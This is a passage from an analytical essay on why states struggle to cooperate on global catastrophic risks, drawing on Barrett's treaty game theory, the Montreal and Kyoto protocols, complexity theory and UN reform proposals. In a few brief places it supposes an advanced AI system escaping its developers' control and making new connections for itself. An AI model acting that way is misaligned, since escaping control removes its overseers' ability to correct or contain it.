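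Hale and Held see the most potential in many organisations working towards a common goal, but only where each can contribute something. A city can reduce its emissions and a foundation can pay for vaccines, but neither can dismantle a nuclear warhead. Hale and Held also found little evidence that campaigners could break the deadlock over nuclear proliferation. The remaining hope for reducing that risk lies mostly with the major powers, but Hale and Held describe their interventions as narrow and easy to reverse.

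### Is gridlock a general condition?

Hale and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that gridlock does not explain every failure and that they had not systematically tested it against other explanations. Even so, Held and his co-authors suggested in *Gridlock*, an openDemocracy summary of the book, that gridlock was becoming a general feature of global governance.

Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, disagrees. Stuenkel (2015), in a *Book review* of *Gridlock*, summarises Drezner's argument that critics focus on famous failures, such as deadlocked trade talks and climate summits, and overlook how well the economic institutions coped after 2008. Faude and Abbott, in *Is global governance fit for crisis?*, also judge that response resilient, but find the response to COVID-19 much weaker. They attribute the difference largely to the mix of available institutions, with more binding rules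 in finance than in health. Such different responses, barely a decade apart, suggest that gridlock is not equally strong everywhere.

Stuenkel accepts that deals have become harder to make, but questions whether the earlier period was as good as it looks. China, India and most of Africa were outside the liberal order for much of that time, so agreement was easier partly because they had no say. He reports that many policymakers in Brasília, Delhi and Pretoria would rather have a voice in a slow system than none in an efficient one. They also value having more powers that can restrain the United States. When World Bank reform stalled, emerging powers created their own development banks, so cooperation on development finance continued.

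The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024) presents an index of 45 indicators for 2013 to 2023, in which participation held up but performance fell in all five areas: security, human rights, climate, health and trade. This supports the gridlock thesis, although larger crises can also lower the scores, even if institutions work no worse than before. The World Economic Forum's *The evolution of global cooperation* finds that overall cooperation has held steady, even though cooperation through global multilateral bodies has largely declined, and that smaller coalitions have continued to work together.

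The World Economic Forum's *The new shape of global cooperation* (2026) includes international internet bandwidth, which is four times what it was in 2019, among its signs of cooperation. But bandwidth measures connection, in Keohane and Nye's terms, and if it makes countries more exposed to one another, it increases the need for agreements without producing any.

*The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times* (Faude and Karlsrud, 2025) updates the thesis by looking at where cooperation has moved. It argues that formal organisations are drifting, meaning that their rules lose their effect because they stay the same while the world changes. In 2024, for example, the Security Council held a record number of meetings but passed the fewest resolutions since 1991. Meanwhile, governments and private groups have created many informal bodies that are easy to set up and leave. *Under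 Cover* (Haftel and Hofmann, 2025) replies that some formal organisations are thriving, and that governments can often switch from a blocked one to another.

The informal bodies can be useful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required every country to outlaw the financing of terrorism but gave few details. Morse describes how the Financial Action Task Force, a non-binding body that the G7 had created to fight money laundering, wrote the specific guidance. But with biological weapons, states have strong reasons to cheat and others would struggle to detect it. Faude and Karlsrud note that even supporters of informal bodies consider them a poor choice under those conditions.

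Among the gravest risks, the thesis fits climate change best, because the growth that open markets encouraged also raised emissions and increased the number of large emitters. It fits nuclear weapons much less well. Hale and colleagues argue that the Cold War made bargaining simpler, since most countries sided with one of two powers and both wanted to avoid nuclear war. But in 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority, with no country able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The talks failed even though the UN was only a year old, had fewer than sixty members, and needed only two of them to agree.

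## Cooperation: which shared problems states can solve by treaty

Four decades after those two-power talks failed, governments began signing a treaty on the ozone layer that every UN member has now joined. The number of parties can't explain the different outcomes. "Cooperation" covers several different problems, some of them fairly easy, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what each government gains or loses by taking part, given what the others do.

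### Coordination and collective action

In a coordination problem, each country wants to do what the others are doing. Once most countries set their clocks by the same meridian, the rest gain by following, so nobody has to force them. In a collective action problem, each country has a reason to leave the effort to others. The standard example is the prisoners' dilemma.

Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 3 and benefits that country and its neighbour by 2 each. The first number in each cell is country A's result and the second is country B's.

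| | B cuts | B doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A doesn't cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by not cutting than by cutting. The same is true for B, so neither cuts and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if both cut.

Now suppose that acting still costs 3, but each country gets a benefit of 4 if both act and none if only one does.

| | B acts | B doesn't act |
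|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A doesn't act** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If state B acts, state A does best by acting too. Both may still fail to act if each doubts that the other will, and a treaty can remove that doubt. Reassurance does not help in the pollution game, because a government gains by not cutting its pollution even when it is certain its neighbour will cut, so a treaty has to change the payoffs.

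Cooperation between sovereign states is hard to enforce. The economist Scott Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that no third party can enforce a treaty and that any state may decline to join. The members must therefore punish violations themselves, and they will do so only if it doesn't hurt them too much.

States can often solve trade problems by treaty. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against it. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade takes place between pairs of countries, so the EU could aim at the United States alone.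 But a country that retaliated against a polluter by polluting more would hurt everybody. The trade regime's success at enforcement therefore depends a good deal on trade being bilateral, and institutions that deal with other kinds of problems can't simply copy it.

Larger groups facing a collective action problem tend to cooperate only partially. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides, uses a model of Barrett's to show why. In the model, each of ten countries can pay 1 to give every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. Three countries can't sustain a treaty, because each would pay 1 and receive 0.9. Four can, because each receives 1.2, and if one left, the others would stop paying too. But a fifth country has no reason to join, because it already gets 1.2 without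 paying and would net only 0.5 as a member. The treaty of four produces a total gain of 8, compared with 20 if all ten took part.

### Four kinds of global public good

A global public good benefits everyone, and nobody can be excluded from it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts such goods by whose effort decides the outcome. He separately treats restraint, where states agree on what not to do.

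| Class | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most capable state or small group | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | The state that does least | Eradicating a disease |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of what all states do | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Mutual restraint | Whether states hold back | Not building a dangerous weapon or AI system |

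Asteroid defence is the easiest of these politically. One country can protect the whole world, and a large country would lose so much in an impact that it has reason to pay even if nobody else does. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, without needing a new treaty. Governments have also set up two bodies linked to the UN, one to detect asteroids and the other to plan a response, according to Arms Control Law's *Planetary Defense and International Law* (2018). They would still have the risks of deflection to negotiate, since a failed attempt could move the point of impact from one country to another.

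Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because a single country with the disease could reinfect the rest. In Barrett's model, a country that eliminates smallpox while others still have it must keep vaccinating, so it may find that the last stage of elimination isn't worth the cost. If every other country has eliminated the disease, eliminating it too lets everyone stop vaccinating. Each government therefore wants to finish if the others will. Some were too poor or disorganised to eliminate smallpox alone, and others helped them. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Benvenisti criticises the WHO's design for assuming that the major powers share a goal, but they did share one on smallpox, and the design worked well.

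The harm from emissions depends only on the world total. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and receives a small part of the benefit, as in the pollution game.

Restraint is harder to classify because the game depends on what governments believe. If a government thinks a new AI system would probably escape control and kill its own citizens, it has reason not to build one whatever its rivals do. If it thinks disaster is unlikely and the first to build the system will dominate the others, it faces a prisoners' dilemma. Two governments with the same interests but different estimates of the danger could therefore disagree about whether they need a treaty.

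### Experiments with a shared target

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) describes an experiment in which the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues (2008) tested whether people would avoid a shared disaster when they could easily afford to. Six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever money they had left; otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it.

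The game has two stable outcomes in which all players do the same thing. If everyone pays €2 a round, each goes home with €20. If nobody pays, each goes home with €4 on average, and no player can do better by paying alone. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. When Milinski's team lowered the chance of loss to 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did. At 10%, refusing to pay is the sensible choice because it leaves a player with €36 on average, compared with €20 if everyone pays.

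Barrett thinks that the five groups failed mainly because they couldn't communicate. He considers a treaty under which each player pays €20. If one player dropped out, the other five would do best to cut their payments to €84 in total, because they know the outsider would rather pay the missing €36 than risk losing everything. The outsider would then end up with €4 instead of the €20 they would have kept under the treaty. Since no player gains by leaving, the treaty is self-enforcing.

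The argument works only if everyone knows the target. Suppose the other five players have paid €100 between them. With a known target of €120, a sixth player who pays €20 keeps €20, and one who pays nothing keeps €4 on average. But if the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and €240, the last €20 only reduces the chance of missing it from 58% to 50%. A player who pays then keeps €11 on average, and one who doesn't keeps €19. The average target is still €120, but uncertainty about it has turned the coordination problem back into a collective action problem.

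Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with groups of ten students, who could exchange proposals and pledges before they played. In some groups the players knew they had to contribute 150 poker chips to avoid a catastrophe. In others they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Groups with a known threshold almost always avoided the catastrophe, even when they were unsure how much they would lose if it happened. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

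Student games like these can isolate a cause. The experimenters changed only one feature, so uncertainty about the threshold must explain the collapse. But the games can't show how often states would succeed. The students played for small sums they had just been given, in identical positions, and with no voters or industries to answer to. States have advantages the students lacked, such as years to negotiate and the chance to trade concessions on other issues, but they can also fail in ways the games leave out. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, object that such models usually have a few types of player and fixed rules, while real groups are large and their ways of interacting change. They would rather study how groups pool scattered information.

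Still, the climate talks look more like the game with the uncertain threshold, because nobody knows exactly what temperature would start the irreversible collapse of a great ice sheet. Governments agreed at Copenhagen in 2009 to try to keep warming below 2°C, but then went on emitting far too much to meet that target.

### How the ozone treaty changed the payoffs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer protects everyone, but each country could save money by letting the others give up the chemicals while it kept using them. If some countries stopped making CFCs, factories elsewhere could supply their former customers, a problem economists call leakage.

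Barrett credits the treaty's design with much of its success. All members have to phase out the gases permanently. Poorer countries got more time, and richer countries pay the poorer ones' extra costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members also agreed to ban trade in the controlled substances with any country that didn't join.

Suppose that, in the example of the ten countries, the trade ban makes a country lose 0.2 for each country it can't trade with, and that seven countries have joined. An outsider gets a benefit of 2.1 but loses 1.4 in trade, which leaves 0.7. If it joins, it gets 2.4, pays 1 and loses 0.4 in trade with the two remaining outsiders, which leaves 1.0. It therefore joins, and the last two have even more reason to follow. With only six members, a country would still do slightly better by staying out. The ban thus turns a collective action problem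 into a coordination problem with a tipping point. To make sure enough countries joined at the start, the drafters required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption before the treaty took effect.

According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. When Russia seemed likely to break its commitments, they hinted at restricting its trade, and that worked too.

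Kyoto had no comparable threat. Its negotiators concentrated on targets and left enforcement for later. In 2001 they agreed that a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country would also have to agree to its limit for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30% above that target. It announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. The good record of the countries that stayed therefore leaves out Canada, which was among the countries furthest from their targets.

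Full membership in a treaty is weak evidence that the treaty works. Barrett notes that nearly every country had joined the 1992 climate convention and that compliance was perfect, but the convention didn't require anyone to cut emissions.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own targets, so they have little reason to stay out and face no penalty for falling short. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes another poker-chip game, which Barrett designed shortly before governments adopted the agreement in 2015 to see how such an arrangement might work. Barrett reported that players set higher targets and pledged more when they reviewed one another's efforts, but didn't contribute more. This is a reason for caution about Rowan's finding that countries respond to their partners' pledges, because Rowan also measured promises.

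### Better incentives or an easier problem?

Kreienkamp and Pegram explain the contrast differently. They count the Montreal Protocol among the successes of the old method, but think the method worked because governments could isolate the ozone problem from the systems around it. They don't think climate change can be isolated, because stopping it means changing energy, transport, farming and much else together. On this view, a trade ban wouldn't have made the Kyoto Protocol succeed.

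Barrett accepts part of this, calling the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harms every country, whereas gradual warming could benefit some. The substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and the companies best placed to sell them were those that made CFCs. But he says protecting the ozone layer only looks easy in hindsight.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) allow a rough comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, because governments have tried to control these gases under both. HFCs don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and Kyoto grouped them with carbon dioxide. Rich countries could meet their Kyoto targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, and factories that released HFCs as a by-product earned large sums from these payments. Barrett cites an estimate that governments could have dealt with these emissions for under €100 million and saved €4.6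 billion in credits. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. China and India have joined the amendment, and the United States Senate, which never voted on Kyoto, approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

HFCs had the same effect on the climate under both treaties, so the change of treaty seems to have mattered, as Barrett would expect. But HFCs come from a limited range of products and factories, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Carbon dioxide makes up about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, and almost all the goods that countries trade involve emitting some. A ban on trade in all those goods would hurt the countries imposing it so badly that few others would believe the threat. The two explanations therefore overlap more than they first appear to, because the separability of the ozone problem helped make enforcement credible.

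Barrett would address climate change through separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it. But Kreienkamp and Pegram regard breaking complex problems into parts as the basic mistake made by the founders of the postwar institutions. The Kigali Amendment shows that governments can split off at least one part of climate change and make progress on it, but it doesn't show that they could do the same with oil and coal.

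### The climate regime in 2026

World greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, reprinted in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The Programme concludes that the world will now exceed 1.5°C of warming, the stricter of the Paris Agreement's two limits. Getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require deep cuts from 2025 levels. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new national targets, but these fall well short of the cuts needed.

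| Year | Cuts needed | Cuts if countries meet their new targets in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and countries' pledges would lower that only to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The assessment it describes also finds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that climate policies reduce emissions. We can't tell from the assessment how much of this progress the Paris Agreement caused, because cheaper technology would have helped without a treaty.

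The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026. That November, the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended two days late without its main political declaration. Governments settled 36 other items, including some on finance and adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, but reached no consensus on the work programme for cutting emissions. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and one could equally blame the governments that refused to include those words.

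Governments in Antalya also argued about the kind of trade measure Barrett discusses. The EU has begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement. In 2000 Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate these emissions for every traded product, and the EU has avoided most of that difficulty by covering only a few basic materials. The charge is meant to prevent leakage, so it is much milder than the Montreal ban. Many developing countries still object to it as unilateral. Barrett had warned that trade restrictions could seem illegitimate and provoke retaliation, particularly if a few powerful countries decided what everyone else owed.

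### Why existential risks are harder

*The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'* (Day, 2024) describes the governance of existential risk as a global public good, which states are tempted to let others pay for. Future people would receive much of the benefit, and no government answers to them. If a country with 4% of today's population pays to reduce such a risk, and the benefit also reaches ten later generations, each as large as the present one, the country's living citizens receive less than 0.4% of the total. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports that players in an experiment by Milinski's group cooperated less when the reward would arrive a few weeks later, and less still when future generations would receive it.

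Free riding can't be the whole explanation. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the risk of human extinction by one in ten thousand would save 34,000 American lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the reduction would be worth $340 billion to the United States alone. A government that cared only about its own living citizens would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on reducing the risk. Day suggests that people neglect such dangers partly because they have never experienced them and find it hard to care a thousand times more about a harm that is a thousand times greater.

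When safety depends on every state's restraint, one defector may be enough for disaster. A country that refuses to cut its emissions makes climate change somewhat worse, but one that releases an engineered virus could cause a disaster even if all the others hold back. Suppose ten states can build something that could end civilisation, and each has an independent 99% chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that all ten hold back for thirty years is about 5%.

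Punishment is also less useful here, because the threat of retaliation works only when there will be another round, and there won't be one after an extinction. Governments also couldn't learn from the failure. The economist Anna Dreber told IPS that the unsuccessful groups in Milinski's experiment might do better if they played again, but governments wouldn't get a second attempt. They would have to detect a violation and stop it before it did any damage, which is much more than the ozone treaty required of them.

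Smallpox illustrates the difference. The Soviet Union donated vaccine to the eradication campaign because it gained from a world without the disease. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the country later produced the virus by the tonne for use in war.

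## Complexity: risks that cross the boundaries of mandates

Barrett disagrees with Kreienkamp and Pegram about what happens when people divide up a problem such as climate change. Dividing works for a complicated problem like designing a jet engine. One team can design the turbine blades while another designs the fuel pump, and the engine will run when they put the two together. In a complex problem, changing one part alters how the rest behave, and a team that works only on that part won't see those effects.

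Most real problems have both complicated and complex parts. Kreienkamp and Pegram class developing, making and distributing a vaccine as mainly complicated work, which experts can plan. Persuading people to take it is complex, because they react to the campaign, to rumours and to what their neighbours do.

### What makes a system complex

Complex systems are open, meaning they exchange goods, energy or information with their surroundings, so it is hard to say where they end. In late February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and most ships stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Moreira da Silva, who heads the UN's Office for Project Services, reported that summer in *It is time for a confidence-building Operational Mechanism* that about five ships a day were passing through, compared with nearly 130 before the war. Fertiliser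 prices had risen by 25–30%, and the World Food Programme estimated that almost 45 million people could fall into acute food insecurity. The Food and Agriculture Organization had warned in March that the disruption was "not only an energy shock", according to IANS's *UN chief sets up task force on Hormuz humanitarian fallout*.

Farmers in Africa and Asia came to depend on one strait without anyone planning it. Fertiliser companies built plants where gas was cheap, shipping firms took the shortest route, and farmers bought what they could afford. Order that arises from many separate decisions, with nobody in charge, is called self-organisation.

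Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its cause. The war caused the disruption in the strait, and by the summer, in Moreira da Silva's judgement, the disruption was fuelling the war. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, and the resulting sales become data for the next round of predictions. Feedback can also stabilise a system, as when a shortage raises prices and producers elsewhere increase their output.

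In a nonlinear system, the size of an effect isn't proportional to the size of its cause. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, mention kelp forests, which sea urchins graze on. A forest can feed a growing number of urchins for years with little visible change. Past a certain number, the urchins strip the reef bare, and it may stay bare even after their population falls to a level the forest once supported.

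The last feature is emergence, in which a system behaves in a way that nobody could discover by studying its parts. World rice prices roughly tripled between late 2007 and spring 2008, although the harvest was good. Other foods had become more expensive, so India, Vietnam and some other exporters restricted sales abroad to protect their own consumers, and importers rushed to buy what was left. Each government had a sensible reason to act, but together they produced a price spike that hurt poor people in many countries.

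### Complexity as a matter of degree

Kreienkamp and Pegram argue that complex systems can be governed despite these features. They draw on the idea of "restricted complexity", which Edgar Morin introduced in 2007 and Malte Brosig later applied to international relations. A system with restricted complexity is partly open, its events usually have several causes, and many actors share authority over it, but its behaviour still follows patterns that people can learn. For example, epidemiologists know roughly how respiratory viruses spread and which measures slow them, even though nobody can say which virus will cause the next pandemic.

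Complexity is then a scale on which a system ranks higher if it has more numerous and varied parts, denser links between them, more levels between the local and the global, and more exchange with its surroundings. Kreienkamp and Pegram describe the change since the 1940s as a relative shift along this scale. They think Hale and colleagues miss something by saying only that problems have become harder.

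Kreienkamp and Pegram don't turn the scale into a score, however, and they accept that complexity depends partly on how well people understand a system at the time. This makes it easy to argue in a circle, by calling a problem complex because governments failed at it and then using its complexity to explain the failure. Complexity can explain a failure only if we judge it on other grounds. If the Montreal Protocol had failed, people would probably now cite ozone as a typical complex problem. Kreienkamp and Pegram say governments could isolate ozone from other problems, but manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the hole over Antarctica surprised scientists in 1985.

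### How failures spread

A simple calculation shows why the links between systems matter. Suppose each failing system is linked to *k* others that are still working, and each of those fails with probability *p*. One failure then causes *kp* more on average, each of those causes another *kp*, and so on. If *kp* is below 1, the failures die out, and the average total, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *kp*).

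| Systems touched (*k*) | Chance that each fails (*p*) | *kp* | Average total of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 | No limit |

Near the threshold, small changes have large effects. Raising *p* from 0.40 to 0.45 doubles the damage. Adding one more link to each system, with *p* still at 0.40, lets a failure spread without limit.

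Even in a network capable of total collapse, a failure often dies out. With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.4, about 56% of failures do so, because the first few neighbours happen not to fail. Three failures in a row would die out about 17% of the time, so a good record over a few decades is weak evidence that a network is safe.

The calculation leaves out a great deal:

- It treats all systems as identical, and their failures as independent.
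- It assumes an endless supply of systems that haven't failed yet. In a finite world, "without limit" means that the failure reaches a large share of the systems connected to it.
- It has no repair crews, and nobody cuts a link when trouble starts.
- It ignores loops. Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause more power cuts.
- It counts a link only as a route for harm, although a country whose harvest fails also needs links in order to import food.

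Some of these omissions make the result too gloomy and others too hopeful, so the numbers are not forecasts. The threshold is more robust. Epidemiologists call the same quantity R, and Fisher and Sandberg give keeping R below 1 as an example of steering a system away from a tipping point.

An agency that looks after one system will probably spend too little on preventing failures there if it counts only the damage within its own field. In the first row of the table, an average cascade includes five failures, four of them in other systems, so the agency would see only a fifth of the benefit of preventing the first. It can make its own system sturdier, but the number of links between systems depends on traders, engineers and other agencies.

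### Which of the gravest risks are complex?

Kreienkamp and Pegram sort global catastrophic risks by complexity as well as severity. Fisher and Sandberg look for five features in each risk: connections, self-organisation, control spread among many actors, sensitivity to small initial differences, and emergence. The table lists their judgements beside the worst cases that researchers commonly discuss.

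| Risk | Worst case | Complexity, according to Kreienkamp and Pegram | Features found by Fisher and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Human extinction | Low | Mostly in the disaster response |
| Nuclear war | Collapse of civilisation | Low | All five for great-power war, two of them qualified |
| Pandemic | Extinction, if the pathogen is engineered | High | All five |
| Climate change | Extreme warming and social collapse | High | All five |
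| Advanced AI | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | Possibly high | Three, with the other two uncertain |

Kreienkamp and Pegram rate asteroids as low in complexity because they come from outside human systems, and nuclear war as low because only a limited number of people can start one. If complexity were the main obstacle, governments should have done well on both. They have done fairly well on asteroids, where Rhodes and Kemp find good coverage of detection and deflection. Rhodes and Kemp also credit treaties with notable reductions in nuclear weapons, but the remaining arsenals could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. An obvious difference is that no government gains an advantage over its rivals from an asteroid.

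This comparison depends on the low rating for nuclear war, which is open to question. Fisher and Sandberg point to arms races, networks of alliances, and incidents that escalate. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles when its satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. A few people control nuclear weapons, but their decisions depend on machines, incomplete information and guesses about what the other side will do. The famine after a nuclear war would be as complex as any other collapse of the world's food supply.

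Kreienkamp and Pegram's complexity rating for nuclear weapons looks too low as a judgement about the danger, because how a nuclear war might start is hard to predict. But it holds up as a judgement about the remedy. Nine governments own all the nuclear weapons, and they could remove most of the danger by agreeing to dismantle them and letting inspectors check, without anyone else having to live differently. To stop climate change, billions of people have to change how they heat their homes, travel and farm. The difficulty of governing nuclear weapons must therefore come largely from something other than complexity.

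AI is harder to classify, but Kolt and colleagues argue that it has most features of a complex system. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall training score will improve as they add computing power, but not which abilities it will gain. Some apparent jumps in ability may come from the tests, since an all-or-nothing score can rise suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Many products also rely on the same few large models, so a flaw in one model can appear in every product that uses it at the same time. In the cascade calculation, many systems would then fail at the start instead of one.

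Kolt and colleagues think that AI systems in closed settings, with few outside connections, are probably less dangerous. This is reasonable for accidents that spread through infrastructure, but less reassuring for a system that has escaped its developers' control, because a capable enough system could make new connections for itself. Fisher and Sandberg accordingly treat AI's connectivity as varying with the scenario.

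Only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the most capable AI models, so restraint at that stage would need the consent of few decision-makers, as with nuclear weapons. But once a model is in use around the world, control passes to many more people, and if its developer publishes the model itself, nobody can recall it. Kolt and colleagues warn that regulators who wait until they understand an AI system's effects may no longer be able to contain them. They compare this to closing a border during an epidemic, which does the most good early on, when officials know least.

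### Spillovers without an owner

Rhodes and Kemp mapped how specialised bodies and treaties cover eight hazards and two drivers, conditions that make people more vulnerable to the hazards.

| Hazard or driver | What exists | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Voluntary principles and talks | Rules on developing the most capable systems |
| Asteroid impact | Detection and plans for deflection | Preparing for an impact |
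| Pandemics, biological and chemical warfare | Broad coverage of human, animal and plant disease | Inspections for biological weapons; weak national health systems |
| Climate change | Treaties on emissions and adaptation | Tipping points; limits on extracting fossil fuels |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding moratorium | Binding rules on research and use |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention | Coping with the aftermath |
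| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists | No body with responsibility for the risk |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight work | No established system |
| Inequality (driver) | Exchange of tax information | No direct governance |
| Ecological collapse (driver) | Treaties on ozone, wildlife and chemicals | Nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water; links between these systems |

The table's AI row dates from 2019. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI, but the panel assesses evidence and makes no rules. Rhodes and Kemp include inequality in the table because researchers have linked it to the collapse of earlier societies, although it could hardly end civilisation on its own. In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, naming deepening inequalities as one of "three existential threats", along with runaway AI and the climate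 crisis, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

A large asteroid impact, a super-volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could each cause much of its death toll by filling the sky with dust or smoke, which would cool the planet and ruin harvests for years. Separate groups of experts deal with the three hazards, and all of them leave the aftermath to the general disaster system. But Rhodes and Kemp find that the UN's disaster office, and the framework governments agreed for it in 2015, concentrate on ordinary natural disasters. That leaves nobody clearly responsible for feeding the world without sunlight. Fisher and Sandberg describe a private group, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, that studies food stockpiles, greenhouses adapted to dim light, and protein grown from microbes.

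The limits of mandates only partly explain why institutions struggle with these risks. The FAO deals with the world's food supply and could probably study how a super-volcano would affect it without a new treaty. But its members have more immediate hunger to worry about, and few voters ask their governments to prepare for such an eruption.

A remedy within one mandate can also do harm in another. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but contribute to global warming. Ozone was therefore less separate from other problems than Kreienkamp and Pegram suggest. Governments closed the gap 29 years after signing the protocol, when they extended its mandate through the Kigali Amendment.

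Solar geoengineering might repeat the pattern on a larger scale, since a country could try to cool its own climate and disrupt rainfall elsewhere. A 1976 treaty bans changing the environment for hostile purposes but permits it for peaceful ones. The Convention on Biological Diversity has a moratorium on geoengineering but can't enforce it, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

Mandates divided by subject leave out the AI risks that those subjects share. Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler argue in *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (2025) that AI's effects are global in that they reach every sector as well as every country. When Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the field, the agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications were each working on AI in their own area, and governments had begun to adapt the road traffic convention for self-driving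 cars. Each of these bodies can set sensible rules for its own machines, but if ships, aircraft and cars all come to rely on the same underlying model, none of these bodies will be responsible for it.

Newer laws can have a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act mentions "systemic risk", but defines it by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety or society. Kolt and colleagues object that this definition amounts to large-scale harm and misses failures that spread between systems in ways nobody foresaw.

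### The emergency platform

In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres tried to fill this gap by proposing an "emergency platform" for crises that spread across borders and sectors. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, traces the idea to the financial crisis of 2008, COVID-19, and the rise in food prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Several UN agencies have a role in such crises, but nobody coordinates them effectively. Hoffman thinks the world can usually see these shocks coming, but that its response is too slow and disorganised.

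The proposed emergency platform would have been a set of procedures, with no permanent staff or building. In the 2021 version, it would start automatically once a crisis was large enough, whatever the cause, and would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and scientists. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) revised the plan so that the Secretary-General would decide when to start it, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the countries affected and others. The decision would depend on how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and on whether existing arrangements could cope. The platform would only coordinate relief and have no authority over the causes of the crisis.

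Most governments liked the idea, but some had reservations. Shortly before they met to adopt the Pact for the Future in September 2024, Hoffman expected them to agree on some kind of mechanism. The commitment they adopted, in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, is to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states, without duplicating the work of bodies that already have a mandate. It doesn't mention a platform. By the middle of 2025, an internal team had written a short paper that listed the existing mechanisms and defined terms. Consultations with governments were due to follow at the end of that year.

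Governments were just as protective of mandates elsewhere in the Pact. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* calls coordination between the UN and the international lenders "crucial, while fully respecting existing governance mechanisms and mandates". The governments evidently understood that the problems overlap, but they preferred to keep the lenders independent. The richest members have the most votes on the lenders' boards.

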